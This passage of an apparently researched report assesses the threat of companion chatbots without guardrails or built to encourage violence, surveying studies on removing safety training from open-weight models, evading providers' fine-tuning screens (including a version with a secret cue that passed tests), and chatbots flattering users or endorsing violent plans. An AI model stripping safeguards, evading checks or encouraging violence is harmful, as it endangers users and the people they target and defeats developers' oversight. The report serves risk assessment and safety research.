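# Companion chatbots without guardrails or trained to encourage violence: how they could arise and how plausible the threat is

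## What the threat is and what would have to be true

A companion agent is a chatbot with a lasting persona that offers friendship, romance or emotional support rather than help with tasks. Such apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Guardrails are the model's safety training and the filters, monitoring and account rules around it that keep the chatbot from producing harmful output. The threat is that somebody distributes a companion agent with no guardrails, or shapes one to urge its users towards violence, and a user then commits an attack they would not otherwise have committed.

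Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, described this worry in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. He had seen altered models reply to a bomb plan by calling it a great idea, in a bubbly tone that he found jarring. This encouragement troubled him more than the dangerous information. He imagined a chatbot encouraging "somebody that has no other kind of social connection" down a darker path, but did not point to an attack that had followed from such encouragement.

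### How a chatbot is put together

Developers build a chatbot in layers, and more than one layer contains guardrails. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through a neural network, which adjusts its internal connections until it predicts well how a text will continue. The resulting base model has no fixed character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models keep to a persona, explains that a base model can play many characters because it can predict what each might say. It can play a kindly doctor or a militia recruiter, since people have written lines for both.

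Developers narrow the range in post-training by giving the model curated conversations to imitate, then rewarding the answers that human raters prefer and penalising the others. This produces the polite, helpful assistant that most people know. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and discourage harm. One of the two questions in *The Assistant Axis* is how reliably a model stays in its assistant role afterwards.

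A companion company adds its own persona to the model, with a name, a way of talking and usually some memory of earlier conversations. Written instructions can create much of this persona, and on some apps the user supplies them. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) set up the test companions in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as loyal, honest, edgy and non-judgemental friends. For a deeper change, the company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The last layer is the app itself, which has filters for harmful messages, monitoring and rules for closing accounts.

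Who can remove these layers depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor, change or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model privately, alter it and pass it on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can easily switch off outside filters and can train the refusals away, without the developer seeing any of it.

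Developers also cannot take back an open-weight model once they have released it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version encouraged self-harm and was excessively sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter the user). OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count.

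### Refusing nothing and urging violence

"A chatbot without guardrails" can mean two different products. One is a companion persona running on an open-weight model from which someone has deliberately removed the tendency to refuse requests. Sellers and users often call such models "uncensored". The chatbot will go along with nearly anything, but the user has to bring up violence first. The bubbly tone that Hunter noticed is probably left over from the ordinary assistant, since removing the refusals doesn't remove the eagerness to please.

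Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, stresses the user's role in his annual report to Parliament, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). He observes that even if a chatbot has its guardrails off, or has been trained to be sympathetic to terrorism, its output depends overwhelmingly on whether the user asks about cakes or murder. For example, a chatbot with an Osama bin Laden persona will provide a lemon sponge recipe if the user asks for one.

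The other product is an agent whose maker has shaped it to encourage violence, through fine-tuning or the persona's instructions. Such an agent can encourage violence before the user has formed any intention to commit it. A study by Dukić and colleagues gives some indication of how much a maker's choices can matter. They opened conversations with ten systems using the same prompts on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate, and coded about 1,800 responses. None of the nine mainstream systems actively encouraged or escalated the hate in more than 5 percent of its responses. The tenth, a fringe social media platform's chatbot, did so in 75.6 percent, and in many of these it added extremist framing that the researchers had not requested.

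That result seems to conflict with Hall's lemon sponge example, because the systems behaved so differently after identical opening prompts. Both observations are probably sound. The user picks the subject, and the maker's choices largely determine which side the output takes. However, the 75.6 percent figure comes from a single product and counts endorsement of conspiracy theories and hatred as well as calls to act. The fringe chatbot's few protective answers came in response to prompts about using violence. So a maker can certainly produce a chatbot that promotes an ideology, but the test gives much weaker evidence that a maker can produce one that pushes a user towards an attack.

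### Assistance and encouragement

Assistance means giving information or planning help to someone who intends violence. Encouragement means approving of the intention, urging it on or strengthening it. Either can occur without the other. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on a test of mainstream chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Perplexity assisted the supposed attackers in 100 percent of responses and Meta AI in 97 percent. ASIS singled out Character.AI, a platform for chatting with personas, for actively encouraging users to carry out attacks in seven cases.

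Researchers have to distinguish sympathy from encouragement, or their results will be hard to interpret. A chatbot that calls a user's anger understandable may be doing what a decent friend would do. Dukić and colleagues therefore record emotional validation as its own category, and they separate "uncritical validation", where the chatbot accepts a harmful framing without challenge, from active encouragement. The last two are harder to tell apart in a real conversation. If a user has already said how they will punish a neighbour and the chatbot agrees that the neighbour deserves punishment, it comes close to approving the act.

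Encouraging violence takes no specialist knowledge, so it is probably harder to prevent by filtering a model's training data than help with weapons is. A model can only help with a weapon if it contains the relevant facts and gets them right, and Hall lists invented answers among the obstacles for attackers who rely on chatbots. Encouragement needs only ordinary language, and a model that can congratulate someone on a new job has the vocabulary to congratulate him on a plan to hurt people. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes material on whole fields of science or engineering. For simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, current research suggests that it does not. They do not discuss encouragement of violence specifically, but it looks much more like a propensity than a field of science.

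The maker of such a chatbot therefore also gains little from having the newest model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, which may matter for hacking but hardly matters for flattery. The difficult part is changing what a person decides. Encouragement has no effect unless it does that, whereas correct instructions are useful to an attacker whatever his mood.

### Who might make one

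The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the maker of a dangerous companion will almost certainly start from someone else's model.

An extremist recruiter has the clearest motive for building a chatbot that encourages violence. Hall considers that a recruiter might train a model on tailored material, or misuse a platform that lets customers create their own chatbots. He also mentions a theory that chatbots could give users questionnaires and refer suitable users to human recruiters. But the recruiter lacks an audience. Allen (2025) points out in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* that until such personas exist in large numbers and can seek people out, users have to find the chatbot themselves and follow where it leads. Kye Allen, who researches far-right extremism, found little evidence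 that any terrorist chatbots existed at the end of 2025.

A careless or indifferent company already has the audience. It doesn't seek violence, but it wants people to keep talking, and a companion that argues with customers may drive them away. Dukić and colleagues expect harmful responses from mainstream systems to come mostly from weak safeguards and failures in training or deployment. The fringe platform they tested falls somewhere between this company and the recruiter because it sells a general-purpose product with a political slant.

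Hobbyists remove models' guardrails because refusals annoy them or because they object on principle. One developer of a tool for doing this, quoted by WYSU, sees a model as a way to retrieve information, like a search engine, and objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. Models without guardrails also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of attacks. A hobbyist may never think about companions, but someone else can turn the model he publishes into one by giving it a name and a loving persona.

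A user can also build an agent for himself. On a persona platform, this takes only a description and no technical skill. With an open-weight model, he can do it on his own computer, where nobody else sees the conversation, and nobody has to distribute a companion. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, cites Matt Kriner of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, who says that would-be attackers have already re-created the Columbine school shooters as chatbots and talked to them. But thousands of people have chatted with murderer personas, and Allen suspects that much of this is morbid curiosity or true-crime fandom. A persona's name also doesn't reliably show why someone made it. For example, Allen tried one with a name adapted from the Christchurch attacker's, and it described itself as a thermal camera from the future.

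### The recruiter and the mirror

Hall calls the recruiter's product a "terrorist chatbot". He warns of a closed loop in which a patient, friendly and always available chatbot talks one-to-one with somebody lonely and unhappy, and no other person is there to object. He writes that he is unaware of anyone designing chatbots for terrorist radicalisation. His nearest case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after confiding in a virtual girlfriend. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, counts the attempt among the first attacks in which AI played a pivotal role, but no recruiter was behind that chatbot.

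Allen takes the terrorist chatbot seriously but argues that a different kind of chatbot radicalisation may be the more likely problem in the near term. An ordinary product, made for benign purposes, adapts to a vulnerable user and affirms his beliefs. Allen calls this "a self-created accomplice". Films and novels that don't call for violence have helped push a few unstable people towards it, as *Taxi Driver* did John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan. Unlike a film, a chatbot adapts to each user. Allen concludes that radicalisation by chatbot, though exceedingly rare, is far more likely than someone harming another person because of *Taxi Driver*.

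An analogy like this can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some measurement, using the real conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, a mainstream closed model. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users voiced violent thoughts about others. According to the paper's main text, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 percent of cases. The caption to its chart gives 33.3 percent for encouragement and only 16.7 percent for discouragement, and the paper's discussion does not reconcile the two accounts. On either figure, chatbots sometimes reinforced users' violent thoughts without anyone having to remove a model's guardrails. But the study covered only people who reported harm, so the rate among ordinary users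 is presumably far lower.

A platform safety practitioner who took part in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) described the same pattern. In this account, chatbots that nobody had built to radicalise users led them to carry out attacks, because the chatbots' purpose was to affirm and support them. The remark is a summary and includes no checkable case details.

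Hall and Allen largely agree on the facts. Hall worries about "a shoal of susceptible loners" who might be vulnerable to one-to-one conversation, and Allen grants that nihilistic extremists, who want destruction and notoriety without a coherent cause, could be the first to build something close to a terrorist chatbot. If a company's own chatbot mirrors its users, the company can correct it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a recruiter's chatbot built on an open-weight model can stay in use for as long as people keep copies.

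### The conditions, and what would count as evidence

For a purpose-made companion agent to cause violence, five conditions have to hold together. Each could fail while the others stand.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers can remove safety training | People with modest skill and money do it, and the model still converses well | Refusals survive determined tampering, or removing them ruins the model |
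| The agent encourages as well as complies | Altered models approve of violent plans over long conversations, more often than the originals do | Stripped models answer questions but stay neutral or talk users down |
| The companion format adds something | Companions challenge users less than task chatbots do, or users trust them more | The difference vanishes when the underlying model is the same |
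| The agent reaches people at risk | Isolated or aggrieved people use such agents, or build their own | Makers are few, hosts remove the agents, or the users are merely curious |
| Encouragement changes what users do | Logs show an intention growing with the conversation, and comparisons rule out other causes | Users had settled on violence beforehand, or wide use brings no added violence |

Allen's mirror needs fewer of these conditions. Nobody has to remove the safety training, which only has to fail in one long conversation, and a company with millions of customers distributes the chatbot. This is a good reason to think the mirror is more likely, at least for now.

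The conditions combine into a rough estimate of how many attacks an agent would cause: the number of users, times the share at risk of violence, times the chance that the agent encourages such a person, times the amount by which encouragement raises that person's chance of attacking. Who uses the agent can matter as much as how many people do, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a mainstream companion has ten million users, one in 10,000 is at risk, the agent encourages a tenth of those, and encouragement adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack, the expected result is one attack. A recruiter's agent with 10,000 users from the same population, all of whom it encourages, yields a hundredth of an attack. But if it attracts people already drawn to violence, so that one user in a hundred is at risk, the expected result is again one attack.

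Feasibility and likelihood require different evidence. Laboratory tests can show whether someone can remove a model's guardrails and whether the resulting model praises a violent plan, but not how many people will build such a chatbot, who will talk to it, or what those people would have done without it. Allen makes this distinction by calling terrorist chatbots "immanent in technological possibility" but not yet imminent as a widespread threat. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against likelihood, but it is weaker than it may seem because a conversation with a private copy of a model may leave no record outside the user's own computer. Dukić and colleagues also note that there is little data of any kind linking extremist conversations with chatbots to real-world action.

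## How safety training is removed and how easily

Researchers have probably tested the removal of safety training more thoroughly than any other part of this threat. Their results leave little doubt that it can be removed from open-weight models. In 2023 a small team could remove it from a large model for under $200, and a year later the computing cost had dropped to a few dollars. The picture is more mixed for closed models because the developer decides what customers can change.

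### Why the training is reversible

A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, and safety training only changes how it responds. Safety training makes refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request, but the model can still comply, and anyone who has the weights can make it likely to comply again.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, a very long list of numbers, to make the answers in a set of examples as probable as possible. The same process teaches the model to refuse if those answers are refusals, and to comply if they are helpful replies to harmful requests. Removing safety training is also easier than adding it, because the developer must teach the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on thousands of subjects, while a person removing the training only needs the model to answer everything.

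In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes to a model. They fine-tuned two models on a handful of harmful examples, and both then complied with many other kinds of harmful request. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, the team noted that the models became more willing to help with bombs or malware without ever being trained to. This suggested that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed bad behaviour the models were already capable of, rather than adding new bad behaviour.

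Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without erasing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity can still separate the two kinds of request after the model has begun to refuse less.

People remove safety training either by training the model further or by editing its weights directly. Further training gives the model new examples until it is more likely to answer than to refuse. Direct editing changes the weights that produce refusals, without training the model on new examples. Either change lasts, whereas a cleverly worded prompt can get a forbidden answer out of an ordinary chatbot but leaves its safety training in place for the next conversation. A lasting change matters for a companion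 agent because it has to behave consistently for months.

### How the cost fell

In October 2023 Qi and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. OpenAI kept the model's weights private but let customers upload examples and pay for fine-tuning. The researchers tested the model with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score was 1.8 percent before fine-tuning and 88.8 percent after it.

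They repeated the experiment on a small open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. (The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.) Ten examples raised the share from 0.3 percent to 50 percent, and a hundred raised it to 80 percent. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, far more than were needed here to weaken it.

The same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported undoing the safety training of a model ten times as large. The model was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had invested heavily in making it safe. The team used one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 percent, and the altered one refused five. On two standard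 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the altered model scored about one percentage point higher than the original. The team did not release the model, its training data or the exact method.

By July 2024 the price had fallen further. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for less than $0.50. Newer techniques then cut the time for the larger model to 30 minutes. According to the paper, such work took hundreds of hours of computing in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Once one person has removed the safety training, others can apply the result to their own copies of the model almost instantly.

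Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget included producing the training examples, whereas the later $2.50 figure covers only computing time, so the eightyfold difference is not a like-for-like comparison. Neither figure includes the researchers' own labour and skill, which would have been the larger expense for most people in 2023.

Removing guardrails takes much less skill than it did then. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in the report republished by WYSU that it used to take a senior employee at a leading AI lab, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Software automates the direct-editing method and can finish in a few minutes. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, so he has some interest in making the problem sound urgent, but his account fits the published figures. People can also download a model that someone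 else has already altered.

Removing safety training now costs so little that the cost hardly helps predict who will make a companion without guardrails. A recruiter, a hobbyist and a lonely teenager can all afford it. Running the chatbot for other people still costs money, and finding users takes effort, but these obstacles have little to do with safety training.

### What closed providers check

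OpenAI's screening did not stop Qi and colleagues in 2023. They later ran their hundred most explicit examples through several filters to test whether better screening might have caught them. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 percent of the harmful instructions and 21 percent of the harmful answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all of them, so a more effective check was already possible.

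Providers have since added checks at several stages. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, in which the provider runs classifiers over the customer's examples before training and rejects a set with too much harmful content. Microsoft screens for categories that include hate, self-harm and violence, and stops the job if it finds content above a certain severity. It also tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all its fine-tuned models.

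Outsiders have seen signs of these checks at work. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on harmless material. Its safety scores followed a very different trend from those of two open-weight models fine-tuned in a similar way, and the team suspected extra moderation behind the scenes. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for producing political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of their test questions asked the model to promote political beliefs.

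The screening also gets in the way of ordinary customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected training files that didn't violate its policies, and says other users have reported the same error. OpenAI would presumably say it has to be cautious, but a provider that rejects too many harmless jobs will lose business.

A more basic weakness of screening the examples is that text that looks harmless can still have harmful effects. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content, and none of the filters flagged them, nor did GPT-4. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst score for harmfulness to 87.3 percent of harmful instructions. Testing the finished model catches some of this, but the team also made a version that did well in a test. Only 4.2 percent of its answers got the worst score, but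 this rose to 63.3 percent when requests contained a secret cue.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested a more thorough approach, in which an AI auditor examines each fine-tuning job. The auditor caught 56.2 percent of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. Even that error rate could be a burden if harmful jobs are rare. If one job in a thousand were harmful, an invented figure, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

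Closed models are still much less attractive to someone who wants a companion that encourages violence, because even if a harmful fine-tuning job gets through, the provider can notice the misuse and shut the altered model down.

### Tampering with 21 open-weight models

The early studies covered only a few models, and each team chose its own method and test, so it was hard to know whether some open-weight models resist tampering better than others. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a developer customising a model for harmless purposes. Six involved further training with harmful intent, and one interfered with the model's internal activity while it was running.

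The team measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. To score high, an answer had to comply with the request and be specific and convincing. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, because a much less capable model is of little use to an attacker. The results therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve, not what to expect from a first attempt.

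Every model had at least one serious weakness, with a worst score above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of harmful training did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but other kinds came close, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which worked best. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that researchers had hardened against such attacks. The hardening clearly lowered the worst score in only one of them, and it also cut that model's general knowledge score by more than half.

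There were some differences between the model families, but they are hard to turn into a ranking:

| Family | What Hossain and colleagues found | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Finished chat models ended up somewhat less harmful than base models. With 4 billion parameters, the averages under malicious tampering were 0.76 and 0.84 | The chat models refused more often, and their harmful answers were also of lower quality |
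| Llama 3 (Meta) | Finished chat models ended up more harmful than base models, most clearly at 1 billion parameters | Both refused about equally often, but the chat models wrote better answers |
| Mistral | The chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after it | Its safety training was weak to begin with |

The Llama result shows that training a chatbot to be helpful can make it more dangerous once its refusals are removed, because it still has the skills it learned for following instructions and writing clear, complete answers. The Mistral result shows that a person looking for a compliant model may not have to remove much safety training.

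In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the findings, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, team member Sirisha Rambhatla calls open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability, and notes that closed models may share some of the weaknesses. The team did not conclude that developers should stop releasing weights, but Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the same announcement that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe no matter who modifies it.

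### A test built around terrorism

Hossain and colleagues used a general set of harmful requests, and their nine kinds of tampering did not include direct editing of the weights. A July 2026 test by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, helps fill both gaps. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives pilot results from the group's benchmark, which is based on real terrorist uses of technology. The pilot collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models, each to a single question with no follow-up.

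The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses. In another 15 percent, they first refused, then provided the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused around 80 percent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about some simpler weapons. Changing the stated reason for a request, but not its technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

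Two of the 27 were stripped models, which other people had made by direct editing. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The overall average includes them, so the other 25 models did slightly better than it suggests. Those 25 refused about 61 percent of the time, assuming every model answered the same number of questions. Ordinary models were therefore much safer than stripped ones, but not reliably safe. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and two Mistral models ranked near the bottom with the stripped ones. Whether a model was open or closed did not explain the ranking.

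Each of the 27 models gave only about 90 answers, so a ten-point difference between two models may not mean much. The pilot used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed. The organisation regards the results as a conservative minimum, since a real user can rephrase a question or keep pressing. That is a fair point about the ordinary models, but rephrasing or pressing makes almost no difference with a model stripped of its safety training that already complies with everything.

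The organisation expanded the test in October 2026 to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Some of the failing models may therefore refuse nearly every request.

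*3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that every model whose safety training had been removed failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters originally scored 97, but about 3 after someone removed its safety training. This comparison is more informative than the averages because it tests the same model before and after removal. The original was among the better performers, so good safety training evidently gave no protection against being removed.

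### Losing safety training by accident

A developer can also weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on popular collections of ordinary questions and answers that a business might use to make a model more helpful. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent with one collection and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent with another. The increases for Llama 2 were smaller, from under 1 percent to between 12 and 19 percent.

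The team offers two possible explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training that rewards helpfulness may conflict with training that rewards refusal. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer ordinary questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model lost far less of its safety than it did when fine-tuned on people's answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to do little harm, and most of the damage probably comes from content or a style that is new to the model.

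A careless company could plausibly end up with an unsafe companion this way. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and doesn't check whether it still works. A company that trains a companion to be warm, devoted and always in character would take a similar risk, and that style may be quite far from the one in which the model learned to refuse. Neither team tested a companion persona, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

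Accidental loss of safety training is also much milder than deliberate removal. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on harmless material, its harmfulness averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. In Qi and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Violence was not among these categories, so refusals about it may weaken less than average.

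Fraser and colleagues measured how much harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakens safety training and found that the measurements were unstable. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, saved 150 versions along the way, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers increased that share substantially in every case, but the amount depended on details that should not matter. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same training data and settings fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the random numbers used in training.

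Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, because a chatbot normally chooses its words with some randomness. One version once scolded the user for a racist request and another time wrote a hostile passage about foreign students. The study's automated judge adds some error too, having agreed with human raters 81 percent of the time in its developers' tests.

A company that tests its companion once and gets a good score may therefore have been lucky. The instability also casts doubt on small differences between models or defences, including some of the differences between families in Hossain and colleagues' results. But it cannot explain a drop from 97 to 3, or a model that refuses 744 requests before tampering and 5 after.

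### Lost quality and the largest models

Removing safety training can also weaken a model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful setting, ignoring quality, the score of one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the general knowledge test fell from 59 percent to 18 percent. The model still counted as highly harmful because it no longer refused requests, but it would probably have given poor help with anything difficult. Studies that report only how often a model refuses can therefore exaggerate the danger.

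The same experiments show that this damage is avoidable, since every model had a setting that made it harmful and kept at least nine-tenths of its general knowledge score. But such tests consist mostly of exam questions, and a companion needs to remember what a user said, stay in character and sound caring. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model lost much of its general knowledge score, its conversation usually got worse too. This doesn't establish that a model which keeps its score will still be a good companion. That seems likely, but there is less evidence for it than for the loss of refusals.

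It is also uncertain how far the findings in *TAMPERBENCH* apply to the largest models. Its main experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, though larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests. After the same kind of harmful training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter relative scored 0.83. But in July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as the largest model in those tests. Researchers have reported removing refusals from an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent it. Removing them does cost more in larger models, and there is less public evidence on how well models of this size work afterwards.

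This uncertainty matters little for a companion that encourages violence, because it doesn't need the newest or largest model. A person can run a small model at home, and the evidence that people can remove safety training is strongest for small models.

### Complying is not encouraging

Nearly all of these figures are rates of compliance with harmful requests, or something close to that. In the tests, the user already wants something harmful and asks for it, usually in a single message. The results don't show how the model would treat someone who is lonely and angry but has no plan, or whether it would bring up violence itself.

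Most of these tests measure whether a model answers dangerous questions, not whether it encourages violence. A model that warns a user about the danger and then answers anyway has complied, but the warning hardly encourages him. Tech Against Terrorism counts such replies separately from refusals. A model could also refuse every question about explosives, and so score very well on most of these tests, but still tell a user that his enemies deserve whatever they get.

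Models with the same compliance rate can differ greatly in how harmful their answers are. In a small demonstration of this, Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative at a family dinner. One produced a dull remark about the economy and the other a stream of abuse. The automated judge marked both as having fulfilled the request, but a separate tool that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text scored the first 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90. The team concluded that failing to refuse is distinct from being toxic, and that researchers should measure how harmful an answer is as well as whether the model gave one.

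In the October results, the stripped Llama model gave detailed responses to requests about radicalisation that the original had refused, according to The Express Tribune. Such responses would help a recruiter with propaganda, but they were replies to explicit requests and don't show whether the model would radicalise the person it is talking to. Samuel Hunter described altered models encouraging a bomb plan, but he was recalling what he had seen and did not say how often it happened.

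Researchers have only recently started to build tests of how chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, reports on a benchmark that tested 11 chatbots and describes this as a risk that almost nobody else is measuring. The benchmark comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Its partner in the project, Digital Public Square, explains in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the benchmark assesses how chatbots behave in conversation. Running this kind of test on a model before and after somebody removes its safety training would show whether the removal changes anything besides the refusals.

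## From a model that never refuses to one that urges violence

For internal evaluations, OpenAI uses a version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its behaviour gives some idea of how a chatbot without refusals treats people who haven't asked for anything harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave it 44 prompts that might bring out malice, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Seven percent of the model's answers were misaligned.

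The model's failures fell into a few narrow areas. In about half of the failures, it recommended suicide in response to a harmless question about a problem in the user's life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model showed no general malice across the questions, so the lack of refusals had not made it malicious overall.

This is only partly reassuring, because a companion app attracts people with problems in their lives. The team also found that fine-tuning the model on harmless text written by people could triple its score, though the failures were still mostly of the same kinds. A company that trained such a model on ordinary text might make it more dangerous without noticing.

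The model also differs from a typical stripped model in how it was made. OpenAI rewarded it for answering every request, including requests for cruel insults, and the researchers suspect that this training led to the suicide advice. People usually make stripped models by editing the weights directly, without such rewards, so a stripped model may well behave better.

Something besides the lack of refusals must therefore lead a chatbot to encourage violence against others. This can be the model's tendency to agree with its user, a persona in its instructions, or training that changes its character.

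### Agreement with the user

A chatbot that encourages violence by agreeing with the user is the easiest kind to make, because the maker doesn't have to add anything. Samuel Hunter told NPR, in a report republished by WYSU, that some models with their refusals removed respond to the idea of building a bomb with bubbly approval. This is probably because they still tend to please the user.

His observation comes from demonstrations, not a controlled study. NCITE (2026), the research centre where Hunter works, describes one that he helped to lead for members of Congress in April 2026. Students and politicians gave uncensored models scenarios involving attacks and explosives. The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE reports detailed answers without refusals, but it doesn't report how often a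 model also approved of a plan, or compare the models with their unaltered versions. Cheerful approval therefore happens, but it is not known how often or how much of it results from removing the refusals.

Mainstream chatbots do this too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it analysed were sycophantic, and that 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots often rephrased what a user had said, took it a little further, and then told the user that they were unique and that their thoughts or actions had grand implications.

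One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to burn them after that, do it with her beside him. The grievance, the target and the intention to kill came from the user. The chatbot accepted them and added a romantic role for the girlfriend, which may have made the plan more attractive.

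Agreement is an unreliable tool for a recruiter, though, because a chatbot that agrees with everything should also agree when the user says he is having second thoughts. Such a chatbot would be most dangerous with a user whose intention is already fairly steady, and least useful for giving a violent idea to someone who has none. This follows from the definition of sycophancy but is worth testing, since a model might respond more enthusiastically to a dramatic plan than to the user's decision to drop it.

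### A persona assigned by instructions

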